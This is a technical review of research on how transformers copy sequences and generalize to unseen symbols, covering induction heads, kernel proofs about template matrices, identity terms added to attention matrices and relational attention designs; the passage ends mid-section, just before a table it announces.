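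To test longer inputs, Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to copy paragraphs of scrambled placeholder Latin, each about 500 tokens long. They excluded outputs whose length was very different from the original's and looked at where the remaining copies first went wrong. Almost every error began after a token that was followed by different tokens at different points in the paragraph. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, so meaningful text probably helps them choose the right next token.

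Every pretrained model was better at copying forward than backward, and at finding the token after a symbol than the one before it, with every prompt and at every length. The theory predicts no difference in either case. In a practical task, too, Llama 3 models listed the entries of a software project's change history almost perfectly in the given order but less accurately in reverse.

Veitsman and colleagues suggest that pretraining strengthens induction heads more than anti-induction heads because next-token prediction favors forward copying. Two experiments support this explanation. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying and barely affected backward copying, while disabling the anti-induction heads did the reverse. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads, and the difference between the two directions largely disappeared.

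Fine-tuning therefore fixed the preference for one direction but not the problem with repeated tokens. This result comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model. Larger models with much longer training contexts might make such errors only at lengths that users rarely reach.

### Nonlinearities made for one task

Attention uses softmax for both averaging and selection, but a different function might suit one of them better. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested how much a transformer gains from nonlinear functions made for a single task in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026). They replaced softmax and GeLU, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers, with adjustable curves made of short straight segments.

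The method has two stages. In the first, eight models with different random starting points learn the same task while sharing one set of curves. The models' weights are trained on one part of the data and the curves on another, which keeps the curves from adapting to particular weights. In the second, the curves are fixed and a new model trains from scratch, so any improvement comes from the architecture rather than from inherited weights.

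The new models learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic with small numbers two to three times faster than a standard transformer. Their results also varied less between random starting points, and their final accuracy on nested arithmetic was higher.

Copying was harder to improve. A standard transformer trained on strings of 2 to 10 tokens failed completely on longer ones. With ALiBi, a positional encoding that penalizes distance, the model copied some slightly longer strings correctly. Teney and colleagues then fitted the curves of an ALiBi model on strings of up to 15 tokens, while still training its weights only on strings of up to 10. This raised accuracy further, including on test strings of 16 to 20 tokens, which were longer than any used to fit the curves or train the weights, but it did not solve the task.

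The gains rarely transferred to other algorithmic tasks. Curves made for addition helped with adding reversed numbers, but many other combinations of curves and tasks did worse than a standard transformer. The eight tasks did not include majority, so it is unknown whether curves that improve copying would harm averaging.

On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over much better between datasets. Nearly all of the gains came from replacing GeLU. Models with softmax replaced barely matched the standard model or did worse, and a replacement that started out identical to softmax hardly changed during training.

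## How a rule learned on some symbols carries over to unseen ones

To find the majority in a string of unseen symbols, a model must tell which positions hold the same symbol. The same/different task, which labels αα as +1 and αβ as -1, tests only this ability. After training on other symbols, the model must output +1 for CC and -1 for CD.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a plain MLP fails on such tasks and that a simple kind of transformer can learn them. Both results depend on how a network compares two strings that have no symbols in common.

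### Similarity without shared symbols

A network is easiest to analyze if training changes only its last layer and leaves all other weights at their random starting values. The frozen layers turn each string into a fixed list of numbers, its *features*. Multiplying the features of two strings x and y entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score, K(x, y). A function that scores similarity this way is called a *kernel*.

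The trained network's answer for a new string x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training strings:

f(x) = c₁K(x₁, x) + c₂K(x₂, x) + … + cₙK(xₙ, x)

Training sets only the weights c. Because CC shares no symbols with any training string, the model's answer for CC uses only scores between strings that have no symbols in common.

For the networks discussed here, renaming the symbols in both strings in the same way leaves their score unchanged. K(AA, BB) is therefore the same as K(CC, DD), and only the templates matter. A small table, the *template matrix* N, holds all the scores:

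| | αα | αβ |
|---|---|---|
| αα | K(AA, BB) | K(AA, BC) |
| αβ | K(BC, AA) | K(AB, CD) |

Suppose for now that no two training strings share a symbol either. Let c_same be the total weight on the αα examples and c_diff the total weight on the αβ examples. The network's answers are then:

- for CC: N₁₁ c_same + N₁₂ c_diff
- for CD: N₂₁ c_same + N₂₂ c_diff

If N is invertible, some choice of the two totals gives exactly +1 and -1, and those totals also fit the training strings. If N is *singular* (not invertible), such a choice may not exist.

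### Why a fully connected network fails

The MLP that Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyzed receives *one-hot* input, which has a separate entry for each symbol at each position, equal to 1 if that symbol is there and 0 otherwise. With frozen features, the similarity of two strings then depends only on how many positions they agree at. AB and AC agree at one position, but AA and BB agree at none, and the same is true of AA and BC and of AB and CD.

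All four entries of N are therefore equal, so the network gives CC and CD the same answer. If each entry is 1, getting both right would require c_same + c_diff to equal both +1 and -1, which is impossible.

Training every layer doesn't solve the problem. The proof uses a symmetry:

1. The input entries for "C at position 2" and "D at position 2" are 0 in every training example, so swapping them leaves the training data unchanged.
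2. The starting weights are random and have the same distribution for every entry. Averaged over many starting points, the trained network's output is therefore the same before and after the swap.
3. The swap turns CC into CD, so the average output is the same for both strings.
4. No number is close to both +1 and -1. For at least one of the two strings, the expected squared error is 1 or more, no better than always answering 0.

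The argument holds for Adam as well as SGD.

However, the proof depends on the one-hot input. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) points out that networks normally convert each symbol into an embedding first. The network uses the same embedding for C at both positions, so C and D can't be swapped at position 2 alone. Swapping them at both positions turns CC into DD, which has the same label, so the contradiction disappears.

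The paper tested this with an MLP that had an embedding layer and four hidden layers. The network trained on half of the symbols and then classified pairs made from the other half. It did much better than chance with more than about 512 symbols in total, and was almost perfect with more than about 4,096. The MLP theorem is correct for one-hot input, but it doesn't show that attention is necessary. Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave their transformer an embedding layer and their MLP none, so their comparison changes the input format along with the architecture.

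### The table of equal positions

Attention compares the positions of a string with each other. If the query-key matrix is the identity, a head's attention scores are the entries of XXᵀ, where X has one row per token. With one-hot tokens, the entry in row i and column j is 1 if positions i and j hold the same symbol and 0 otherwise:

| String | Row 1 of XXᵀ | Row 2 of XXᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
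| CD | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Renaming the symbols never changes the table XXᵀ, so AA has the same table as CC, and AB has the same table as CD. A rule based on this table therefore also applies to unseen symbols.

A toy kernel shows how. To compare two strings, count the places where both of their tables contain a 1, and divide by two. Two αα strings have four such places and get a score of 2. Any other combination of αα and αβ has two and gets a score of 1. This gives

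N = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. Fitting the two labels means solving

- 2c_same + c_diff = 1
- c_same + c_diff = -1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives c_same = 2, so c_diff = -3. The answer for CC is 2 × 2 - 3 = +1, and the answer for CD is 2 - 3 = -1.

If N is invertible but nearly singular, small errors in the similarities can change the answer. For example, if the top left entry were 1.01 instead of 2, the weights would be 200 and -201, and the answer would be the small difference between two large contributions. Boix-Adserà and colleagues add an identity term to the query-key matrix to make N less nearly singular.

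### Random attention weights already carry the information

The query-key matrix of an untrained transformer is random, but copies of the same symbol still get the same score, apart from the effect of positional encoding. A simplified example shows why this is enough to distinguish the templates. Suppose every string ends with a separator token, where the model gives its answer. Each head randomly gives each symbol a score of +2 or -2, and always gives the separator a score of 0.

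- For CC, both symbols have the same score in every head. The separator's attention weight is 0.06 in half of the heads and 0.79 in the other half, which averages 0.43.
- For CD, the two scores differ in half of the heads, and the separator then has a weight of 0.12. Its average over all heads is only 0.27.

The separator is the only token that two strings without common symbols share. With many heads, their similarity after the attention layer is therefore the product of their average separator weights:

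N_attn = [[0.181, 0.115], [0.115, 0.074]]

This matrix is singular because its entries are products of the same two averages. But its entries aren't all equal, and the nonlinear MLP layer that follows can make the final template matrix invertible.

### The generalization theorem

The theorem by Boix-Adserà and colleagues covers any finite set of templates with numerical labels, as long as no string matches two templates. It therefore includes template majority, but not tasks whose answer is itself an unseen symbol. Take a string x that matches a template z. Except with a probability of at most δ + e^(-cn), the gap between the model's answer for x and the correct label for z is no larger than

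C(√(log(1/δ)/n) + √(1/ρ))

Here n is the number of training examples, ρ measures the diversity of their symbols, and δ is a failure probability that the user of the theorem can choose. The constants C and c depend on the task and the architecture.

The term with n is the error from noise in the training labels, which averages out with more examples. The term with ρ is the error from training strings that share symbols by chance. Both n and ρ must grow for the total error to vanish.

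The theorem makes these assumptions about the model:

- It has one attention layer with many heads, followed by an MLP layer, and both are infinitely wide.
- All weights except those in the last layer stay at their random starting values.
- Training minimizes the squared error plus a *ridge penalty* of strength λ, which favors small weights.
- Every template ends with a separator token.
- The nonlinear function in the MLP layer is a cosine. Boix-Adserà and colleagues expect most others to work too.

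The cosine's frequency and phase, the scale of the attention scores and the strength of the positional encoding can take almost any values.

The proof has four steps:

1. If the symbols are diverse enough, most pairs of training strings have none in common. Their similarities are then entries of N, and the full n × n table of similarities consists mostly of constant blocks, with one block for each pair of templates.
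2. An unseen string such as CC has almost the same similarities to the training strings as AA does.
3. If N is invertible, the fitted model therefore gives CC approximately the average label of the αα training examples, which is +1.
4. For the transformer, N is invertible.

Step 4 takes the most work, because there is no simple formula for the average of a softmax over random weights. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that a weaker condition on the attention layer is enough. For two templates, the condition is

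N₁₁ + N₂₂ ≠ 2N₁₂

where the entries are similarities after the attention layer. In the separator example, the left side is 0.254 and the right side is 0.231. The cosine layer turns such similarities into exponentials. With a suitable frequency and phase, the determinant of the final matrix is proportional to e^0.254 - e^0.231, which isn't zero, so the matrix is invertible. With one-hot input and no attention, both sides are equal and the condition fails.

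For more than two templates, the condition compares the sum of the diagonal entries with the sum for every other way of pairing the templates. Boix-Adserà and colleagues expand the attention similarities as a power series, up to tenth-order derivatives, to show that the condition holds for at least one choice of settings. Because the similarities depend smoothly enough on the settings, the condition must then hold for almost all choices.

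However, the proof has a gap. It uses a penalty λ proportional to n, so the answers stay shrunk towards zero even as n grows. In the toy kernel, with λ = n/20 and equal numbers of αα and αβ examples, CC gets +0.84 and CD gets -0.76 no matter how many examples there are. The signs are correct, but the error doesn't vanish, contrary to the theorem.

A penalty that grows more slowly than n removes this problem but makes the fit more sensitive to shared symbols. Balancing the two effects within the same proof gives an error term of about ρ^(-1/4) instead of ρ^(-1/2). The main conclusion still holds because the error vanishes as n and ρ grow. But reducing this term tenfold would take 10,000 times as much diversity, rather than 100 times.

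### Data diversity

Each symbol has some probability of filling one of a given template's wildcards. Data diversity, ρ, is 1 divided by the largest of these probabilities across all symbols and templates.

With 1,000 equally likely symbols, a given symbol appears in an αβ example with probability 2/1,000 and in an αα example with probability 1/1,000. The larger probability gives ρ = 500, so √(1/ρ) is about 0.045. The theorem multiplies this by the unknown constant C, so it doesn't give a usable error estimate for a particular task.

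A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee high diversity. If one of the 1,000 symbols appeared in a tenth of the αβ examples, ρ would be at most 10.

The chance that two training examples share a symbol also depends on their templates. Guan and Bradic calculate it for each pair of templates, and for 1,000 symbols their formulas give:

| Pair of examples | Formula for m symbols | Chance for m = 1,000 |
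|---|---|---|
| αα and αα | 1/m | 0.1% |
| αα and αβ | 2/m | 0.2% |
| αβ and αβ | (4m - 6)/(m(m - 1)) | 0.4% |

These percentages are small, but a training set with 500 examples of each template has 499,500 pairs, of which about 1,120 share a symbol. Each example therefore shares a symbol with about two others on average.

In their experiments, Boix-Adserà and colleagues drew n training examples from an alphabet of n symbols. With two wildcards per template, ρ was n/2. Larger training sets were therefore also more diverse, so the improvement with n doesn't show how much size and diversity each contributed.

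### Why the pattern of overlaps matters

ρ alone doesn't even determine the chance that two examples share a symbol. Suppose the αβ examples are AB, BC, CD and DA, each equally likely. Every symbol appears in half of the examples, so ρ = 2, and two random examples share a symbol three quarters of the time. If the only examples are AB and CD, ρ is still 2, but two random examples share a symbol only half the time.

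Guan and Bradic therefore describe the overlaps with a *collision graph*. Each training example is a point, colored by its template. A line connects two examples if they share a symbol that fills a wildcard in at least one of them. The graph shows which templates the overlaps connect and whether a few examples account for most of the overlaps.

The toy kernel shows why the templates matter. Suppose overlaps raise the average similarity for one pair of templates by 0.2. The model fits its weights to these distorted similarities, but an unseen string still has the original similarities to the training strings. Without a ridge penalty, the answers become:

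| Pair of templates with raised similarity | Answer for CC | Answer for CD |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| αα and αα | +0.67 | -1.00 |
| αβ and αβ | +1.00 | -0.57 |
| αα and αβ | +2.14 | -1.79 |

The same increase affects only CC, only CD or both, depending on where it occurs. Overlaps between αα and αβ have the largest effect because they bring N closer to being singular.

Guan and Bradic study classification with logistic loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct label a higher probability. They compare the trained model with an ideal one whose training examples never overlap. The ideal model's *margin* is how far its score is from zero on the correct side. If the overlaps change the score by less than this margin, the trained model still gives the right answer.

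The main theorem bounds this change, with high probability, by the smallest of five bounds calculated from the collision graph. Only the sign of the score has to be correct, so the shrinkage that affects the squared-error theorem does less harm here. The penalty still involves a trade-off. A smaller λ gives the ideal model a larger margin, but the terms in the bounds for overlaps between training examples grow like 1/λ².

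Overlaps can also cancel. Guan and Bradic give an example with two other templates, αβα with the label +1 and αββ with the label -1. In both templates, the pair (α, β) is (A, B), (A, C), (D, B) or (D, C). Suppose that sharing α raises the similarity of two examples by 1, while sharing β lowers it by 1. The changes are then:

| | ABB | ACC | DBB | DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 0 | +1 | -1 | 0 |
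| ACA | +1 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| DBD | -1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| DCD | 0 | -1 | +1 | 0 |

Twelve of the 16 pairs share at least one symbol. The four on the main diagonal, such as ABA and ABB, share both, so the two effects cancel within the pair. The other eight have a nonzero change, but the changes in every row and column sum to zero. In the ideal model, all examples of a template have the same weight, so these changes do not affect the answer to a first approximation. Judged only by the number of overlaps, the data would seem very poor.

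The cancellation depends on the assumed signs. If sharing β also raised the similarity by 1, every row would add up to 4. Guan and Bradic chose the signs for illustration, so a real transformer's similarities might not cancel this way.

A further test used eight training sets with the same three templates and labels but different patterns of overlap. The pattern determined which of the five bounds was smallest. One worked best when overlaps were rare or limited to a few template pairs, and another worked best when they formed a dense cluster.

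### What frozen features leave out

Both transformer theorems assume that training changes only the last layer. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested this kind of training on the templates αβα and αββ, and the transformer learned to classify strings of unseen symbols. However, it needed more examples and more passes through the data than a transformer with every layer trainable. Starting with larger attention weights helped, perhaps because this makes the softmax more selective and the differences between templates larger.

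Neither theorem explains why training all the layers works better. Guan and Bradic also note that their theory leaves out the path training takes and the effects of finite width.

Experiments with MLPs show how much it can matter whether features change during training. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, represent each symbol by a random vector of d numbers and train an MLP to classify two vectors as the same or different. They vary the *richness* of training, or how much the network's internal features change. In the *lazy* limit, the features hardly change, as in the theorems with frozen features.

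A network with four hidden units can nearly solve the task. Let S(x) be the sum of the entries of x. The network computes

|S(x) + S(y)| - k|S(x) - S(y)|

and answers "same" if the result is positive. For identical vectors, the part multiplied by k is zero, so the answer is always correct. For different vectors, the answer is correct with probability (2/π) arctan k, which is 50 percent for k = 1, 94 percent for k = 10 and 99 percent for k = 100.

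With rich training, MLPs learned weights with the same structure. Hidden units that favored "same" applied nearly the same weights to both vectors, and those that favored "different" applied nearly opposite weights. An approximate formula by Tong and Pehlevan predicts 91 percent accuracy on unseen symbols after training on three symbols and 97 percent after training on five. The prediction doesn't depend on d and closely matched their simulations.

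Lazy networks needed far more symbols. Tong and Pehlevan prove an upper bound on the test error of lazy networks that shrinks like e^(-L/d²), where L is the number of training symbols and d is the dimension. Doubling d therefore requires at most about four times as many symbols.

The template matrix helps explain why a higher dimension makes lazy training harder. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so strings without common symbols all have almost the same similarity. On average, the template matrix of a frozen MLP is approximately

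N ≈ p[[1, 1], [1, 1]] + (q/d)[[2, 1], [1, 1]]

where p and q are constants that depend on the network. The second matrix is the one from the toy kernel, so the information about equal symbols is present, but it shrinks as d grows. Only at infinite d does N become singular, as it is for one-hot input.

Rich training also helped with images. One task was to determine whether two small blocks of random pixels in an image had the same pattern. A rich MLP classified new patterns perfectly at every image size tested, while the accuracy of lazier networks fell as the images grew. Another task was to recognize rotated copies of shapes made from five squares. A richly trained MLP learned to do this without a special training sequence, although an earlier study had found that an MLP did no better than chance without one.

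Richer networks didn't always do better. The richest network did worst at judging whether two photographs belonged to the same category when the test used categories absent from training. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it may have overfitted the limited number of training images.

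## Majority over unseen symbols and the identity term in query-key matching

The same/different task takes a single comparison, but template majority takes several. The model has to compare the first symbol with each of the others and decide whether more than half of them match. Boix-Adserà and colleagues make such comparisons easier by replacing the query-key matrix W_K W_Qᵀ with

W_K W_Qᵀ + aI

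Here I is the identity matrix, and a is a trainable number, separate for each head. The change adds aXXᵀ to the attention scores, where XXᵀ marks which pairs of positions hold the same symbol. If a is positive, every position attends more to copies of its own symbol, whether or not that symbol occurred in training.

### A string of five symbols

A hand-built head illustrates how this can solve template majority at length 5. Let a = 1, embed the symbols as one-hot vectors and set W_K W_Qᵀ to zero. From the first position, every copy of the first symbol gets a score of 1, including the first position itself, and every other symbol gets 0. If m of the five positions hold the first symbol, the first position gives itself a weight of

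e / (me + 5 - m)

The weight falls as m rises, because more copies share the attention:

| Copies of the first symbol (m) | Example | Templates | Label | Weight on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | QQQQQ | 1 | +1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | QQQRQ | 4 | +1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | QRQRQ | 6 | -1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | QRRRQ | 4 | -1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | QRRRR | 1 | -1 | 0.40 |

A cutoff of 0.25 separates the two labels. The head can use position to output the weight without identifying the symbol. Suppose the first position also carries a marker, and the value-output matrix passes on the marker and discards the symbol. The output at the first position is then 0.23 times the marker for both QQQRQ and CCCDC. The identity term would also match the marker with itself, but W_K W_Qᵀ can cancel that. The MLP turns the number into +1 or -1, and a second layer can carry the result to the position where the model answers.

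The second layer matters because the generalization theorem for unseen symbols, which inspired the identity term, concerns a one-layer model that couldn't use the term in this way. That model answers at a separator token, which matches none of the symbols, so with one-hot embeddings the identity term only changes how much the separator attends to itself.

A larger a makes the labels easier to separate. As a grows, the weights for m = 4 and m = 3 approach 1/4 and 1/3. A negative a also works, since a = -1 gives weights of 0.15 and 0.12. The labels are harder to separate in longer strings. With a = 1, the weights in the two closest cases differ by 0.003 at length 21, compared with 0.039 at length 5.

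This all depends on different symbols having clearly different embeddings. If every pair of symbols had a cosine of 0.9, the difference at length 5 would shrink from 0.039 to 0.004. Freezing the embeddings at their nearly perpendicular starting values, as Lazić and colleagues did in some experiments, prevents this.

### Why a standard head needs many symbols

A standard head can learn the same matching, but only from particular symbols. With one-hot embeddings, the score of Q against Q is a single entry of W_K W_Qᵀ. Training on strings with repeated Qs changes that entry and leaves the entry for an unseen C at its random starting value. The identity term adds the same number a to every diagonal entry, so what the model learns about Q through a also applies to C.

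With ordinary embeddings, some of the learning does carry over. Suppose the embeddings are random vectors of length 1 with d entries, and training adds the same multiple of xxᵀ to the query-key matrix for each of n training symbols x. The score of an unseen symbol against itself then rises by about

n / (d + n - 1)

times as much as that of a training symbol. For d = 128, this fraction is 0.11 with 16 training symbols, 0.50 with 128 and 0.89 with 1,024. Enough different symbols together produce something close to a multiple of the identity. This simplified calculation leaves out what the model learns from unequal pairs, but it suggests why a standard transformer needs so many symbols to learn such a simple rule.

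In a single standard head, W_K W_Qᵀ also can't equal the identity in most of the experiments by Boix-Adserà and colleagues. Embeddings there have 128 entries, but each head's queries and keys have only 64, so W_K W_Qᵀ has rank at most 64. Adding aI to it removes this limit.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues justify the term through the template matrix N from the kernel argument. If no two training examples share a symbol, their error bound becomes

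C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C‖N⁻¹‖/n

where n is now the number of training examples and ‖N⁻¹‖ is large when N is nearly singular. For the toy matrix [[2, 1], [1, 1]], ‖N⁻¹‖ is about 2.6. If the top left entry were 1.01, it would be about 200, and making the second term equally small would take 77 times as many examples. The proof has the same gap as the main theorem. Closing it changes the form of the second term, but the number of examples needed is still proportional to ‖N⁻¹‖. What the argument lacks is a proof that training a actually makes N less singular. The evidence for that step comes from experiments.

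### The majority experiments

For template majority at length k, Boix-Adserà and colleagues drew n training strings from the 2^(k-1) templates, again with an alphabet of n symbols. They trained a transformer with two layers, 16 heads per layer and an embedding dimension of 128, using Adam for 1,000 passes through the data. They tested it on 100 strings from a separate alphabet of 100 symbols. The reported results are for the model from whichever pass did best on another 100 strings, drawn from a third alphabet.

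Adding identity terms to both the query-key and the value-output matrix cut the data needed by at least a factor of ten. The comparison changed both terms at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The query-key term probably accounts for most of the reduction, since Guan and Bradic found that it matters most on another task with fixed labels, telling αβα from αββ.

A model can get a mean squared error below 1 on this task without comparing any symbols. Always answering 0 gives an error of 1, but at odd lengths most templates have the label -1, so a constant negative answer can do better. At length 5, 11 of the 16 templates have that label, and always answering -0.375 gives an error of 0.86. At length 3, the best constant answer gives an error of 0.75.

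Majority should also be harder than telling αβα from αββ, for two reasons. The first is that its signal is smaller. With a = 1, the last position gives the first position a weight of 0.42 in αβα and 0.16 in αββ. This difference is about seven times as large as the one between the closest cases of length-5 majority.

The second reason is that majority has more templates, so each one has fewer examples. With 1,024 training strings, the two-template task has about 512 examples per template, while majority has 64 at length 5 and one at length 11. In the kernel proof, the template with the fewest examples limits the guarantee. A trained network may do better than the guarantee, because the 16 templates at length 5 have only five different values of m and the network can treat templates with the same m alike.

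Experiments with randomly chosen templates are consistent with this. With two templates and two wildcards, performance fell as the templates got longer. It also generally fell as the number of available wildcards increased. Performance improved quickly when the templates could also contain ordinary tokens, probably because an ordinary token can identify a template without any comparison between positions.

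### Effects of the other settings

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested most other settings on αβα against αββ. Their theory assumes one layer, infinite width and infinitely small training steps, so it makes few predictions about them:

| Setting | Effect on unseen symbols | Predicted by the theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads per layer | More heads are better than one | Fits, since the theory assumes infinitely many |
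| Depth | No clear effect with 512 examples; deeper is usually better with 1,024 | No |
| Embedding dimension | Smaller is generally better | No |
| Batch size | Smaller is better, most visibly with 512 examples | No |
| Learning rate | Too high or too low hurts, even with a training loss near zero | No |
| Starting attention weights, with only the last layer trainable | Larger is better, in a test of 1, 8 and 64 times the standard size | No, the theorem allows almost any size |

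The result for batch size may partly reflect the number of updates. With 512 examples, a batch size of 1,024 gives one update per pass, or 1,000 in total, while a batch size of 64 would give 8,000.

The effect of the embedding dimension fits the calculation above. With 1,024 training symbols, an unseen symbol gets 89 percent of the learned increase at d = 128 but only 50 percent at d = 1,024. Guan and Bradic tested a wider range of dimensions, from 64 to 4,096, on two tasks with fixed labels. Standard transformers failed to generalize across a wide range of dimensions and sample sizes. With the query-key identity term, the test error approached zero as the number of examples grew. They used a learning rate ten times lower for dimensions of 1,024 and above, so differences across dimensions may partly reflect the learning rate.

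Their version of the term also has a fixed multiplier of 100, which the model applies to the trainable number a before adding it to the scores. Since a starts at zero, 1,000 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001 could bring it to only about 0.1, which the multiplier raises to about 10. Some of the benefit may therefore depend on how fast the term can grow.

Guan and Bradic's main text describes one-layer models in which only the unembedding is trained, but their appendix lists two layers and trainable identity terms. The appendix must be closer to what they ran, because identity terms that start at zero and are never trained would have no effect.

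### Giving the table of matches to an MLP

A more direct approach is to compute XXᵀ in advance and include it in the input. Boix-Adserà and colleagues did this for an MLP, which otherwise fails on unseen symbols when its input is one-hot. For a string of five symbols, XXᵀ adds 25 numbers. Its first row has a 1 for each copy of the first symbol, so the row sums to m, and checking whether that sum exceeds 3.5 solves template majority.

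The theory predicts that this will help, because the toy kernel compared strings using these tables and its template matrix is invertible. The earlier impossibility proof also no longer applies, because CC and CD now differ in an entry that varied during training.

The drawback is that someone has to know in advance that equality matters. The table also has k² entries (16,384 for a string of 128 tokens), and an ordinary MLP accepts only one input length. A transformer with the identity term computes the same comparisons inside attention and can learn to ignore them by setting a to zero.

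### Heads that pass on relations

Other architectures build comparisons into the network more deeply. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) traces the idea through several earlier designs, including CoRelNet (2022), which uses a matrix of similarities as its representation of the input. Another, the Abstractor (2024), has heads that choose positions in the usual way but pass on abstract tags instead of the tokens' own features. The hand-built majority head works the same way, with the position marker as its tag.

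Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, go a step further and let a head pass on the result of a comparison. Their relational attention computes, for position i,

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (r(xᵢ, xⱼ)W_r + sⱼW_s)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, r(xᵢ, xⱼ) is a list of learned comparisons between the two tokens, and sⱼ is a tag that identifies position j.

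This suits majority well. If the attention is uniform and r is 1 for equal symbols and 0 for different ones, the first part of the output at position 1 is m/5. The closest cases give 0.8 and 0.6, compared with 0.23 and 0.27 for the hand-built head. The gap between them also shrinks more slowly with length, as 1/k instead of 1/k².

However, the model still has to learn r, so the problem with unseen symbols can return. Passing both tokens in a comparison through the same matrix W reduces this problem. The comparison of x with itself is then the squared length of Wᵀx, which is never negative. With a wide random W, this value is about the same for every symbol, and comparisons between perpendicular symbols are close to zero. The untrained model therefore already has something like an identity term.

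Altabaa and Lafferty's Dual Attention Transformer combines relational heads with ordinary ones. On a set of visual puzzles about relations between objects, it needed less training data than standard transformers, especially on the hardest puzzle, which asks whether two relations match. A version with only relational heads did slightly better than the mixture. The mixture also raised image recognition accuracy on the CIFAR-10 dataset from 86.4 to 89.7 percent with fewer parameters.

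Brasoveanu and colleagues tested the design on English, using only 10 million words of training text. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the best model with relational heads scored 70.7 percent and the best standard transformer scored 68.2 percent. Adding more relational heads did not help further. Among models with 12 heads, an even split scored highest, but accuracy tended to fall as the relational share rose, perhaps because each relational head replaced an ordinary one. The two kinds of model also differed in their starting weights and feed-forward activation functions, so relational attention may not account for the whole gain.

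None of these experiments tests template majority, and the grammar test doesn't measure generalization to unseen symbols.

*Names Don't Matter (2026)* offers a stronger guarantee. Its transformer is designed so that renaming the symbols doesn't affect it, so it doesn't have to learn this from varied data. The model did better than standard models and models with random embeddings on problems in propositional logic and in temporal logic, which describes how truth changes over time. The benefit was largest where the relations between symbols were the main difficulty.

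### Starting near the identity

Training sometimes produces an identity-like query-key matrix even when the model has no explicit identity term. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (Trockman and Kolter, 2023) reports that the query-key product in pretrained image transformers often has a clearly positive diagonal. Trockman and Kolter gave untrained models a similar structure by initializing the query-key product near 0.7 times the identity plus random noise, and the value-output product near -0.4 times the identity. This raised one small model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.4 to 91.4 percent.

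The identity probably helps here for a different reason than it does for majority, and seems to work mainly by favoring nearby patches. Trockman and Kolter calculate that their starting weights make each image patch attend to itself and to patches with similar positional encodings, which are mostly its neighbors. Accuracy fell by almost three points when random positional encodings replaced sines and cosines. The pattern was less clear in language models, where the query-key diagonal was often negative.

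Boix-Adserà and colleagues found strong diagonals in some heads of pretrained GPT-2. When they fine-tuned the pretrained model to distinguish αβα from αββ, it did better than a GPT-2 that started from random weights. They suggest the diagonals may explain this, although pretraining changes much else.

Adding an identity term helps only slightly on ordinary text. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia articles with both identity terms, which added 288 parameters to a model with 117 million. The change lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64.00 to 60.46 on the small WikiText-2 dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on the much larger WikiText-103.

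In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) trained small character-level language models that differed only in their starting weights. In some models, the key matrices started as exact copies of the query matrices, which makes the product of the two roughly proportional to the identity. After training, the query and key matrices still had a similarity of 0.45 in these models, compared with 0.19 in models with independent starting weights. But the validation losses were 1.191 and 1.197 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

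This is consistent with the results on templates, because the identity term helps most when the test symbols are new. A character model sees almost all its symbols many times in training, so it can learn to match each one separately.

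## Why transformers fail to copy an unseen symbol, and the identity term that repairs it

The query-key identity term helps a head find matching symbols, but the head must then pass the right symbol to the output. The one-token copy task isolates this second step. In this task, a model trained on A, B and C receives D.

With only one token in the input, softmax gives it a weight of 1 in every head, so the query-key matrices have no effect. In the attention-only network that Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyzed, the score of output token y for input x is

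e_xᵀ M e_y

Here e_x and e_y are the tied embeddings of the two tokens, and M is the sum of the value-output matrices W_V W_Oᵀ over all heads. For now, we can ignore the position vector that the full formula adds to e_x.

If M is the identity matrix, the score is the dot product of the two embeddings. When the embeddings have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, the score is 1 if y is the input symbol and close to 0 otherwise. The network can therefore represent a rule that copies every symbol in its vocabulary, including D. But training on A, B and C doesn't usually produce the identity matrix.

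### What training on A, B and C changes

At the start of training all scores are close to zero, so each of the m tokens in the vocabulary has a probability of about 1/m. A gradient step on the example "A gives A" then changes M by a small multiple of

e_A (e_A - ē)ᵀ

where ē is the average of all the embeddings. With many random embeddings this average is close to zero, and the change is roughly e_A e_Aᵀ. It raises the output A for inputs that resemble A, and does nothing for inputs perpendicular to A.

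Suppose the four symbols A, B, C and D have the embeddings (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). If we leave out the small average, one training step on each of A, B and C puts the same positive number in the first three diagonal entries of M and leaves the fourth at its starting value. The model now favors the right answer for A, B and C but is still at chance on D.

Real embeddings are only nearly perpendicular, so some of the learning carries over. For two random vectors of length 1 with d entries, the squared dot product is 1/d on average. After one step on each of n training symbols, in units of the step size:

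1. An unseen symbol's own score has risen by about n/d, because each training symbol contributes 1/d.
2. A training symbol's own score has risen by about 1 + (n - 1)/d, because it also contributes 1 to itself.
3. The first divided by the second is n/(n + d - 1), or roughly n/(n + d).

The same fraction came up for the query-key matrix. With 100 training symbols and 900 dimensions, the first update helps an unseen symbol about 0.1 times as much as a training symbol. With 900 training symbols and 100 dimensions, the fraction is 0.9.

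This is an illustration rather than a prediction of accuracy, because it ignores competition between outputs. D resembles some training symbols slightly more than others, and their scores rise too when D is the input. The table shows typical values from the same simplified calculation, scaled so that a training symbol's own score is 1:

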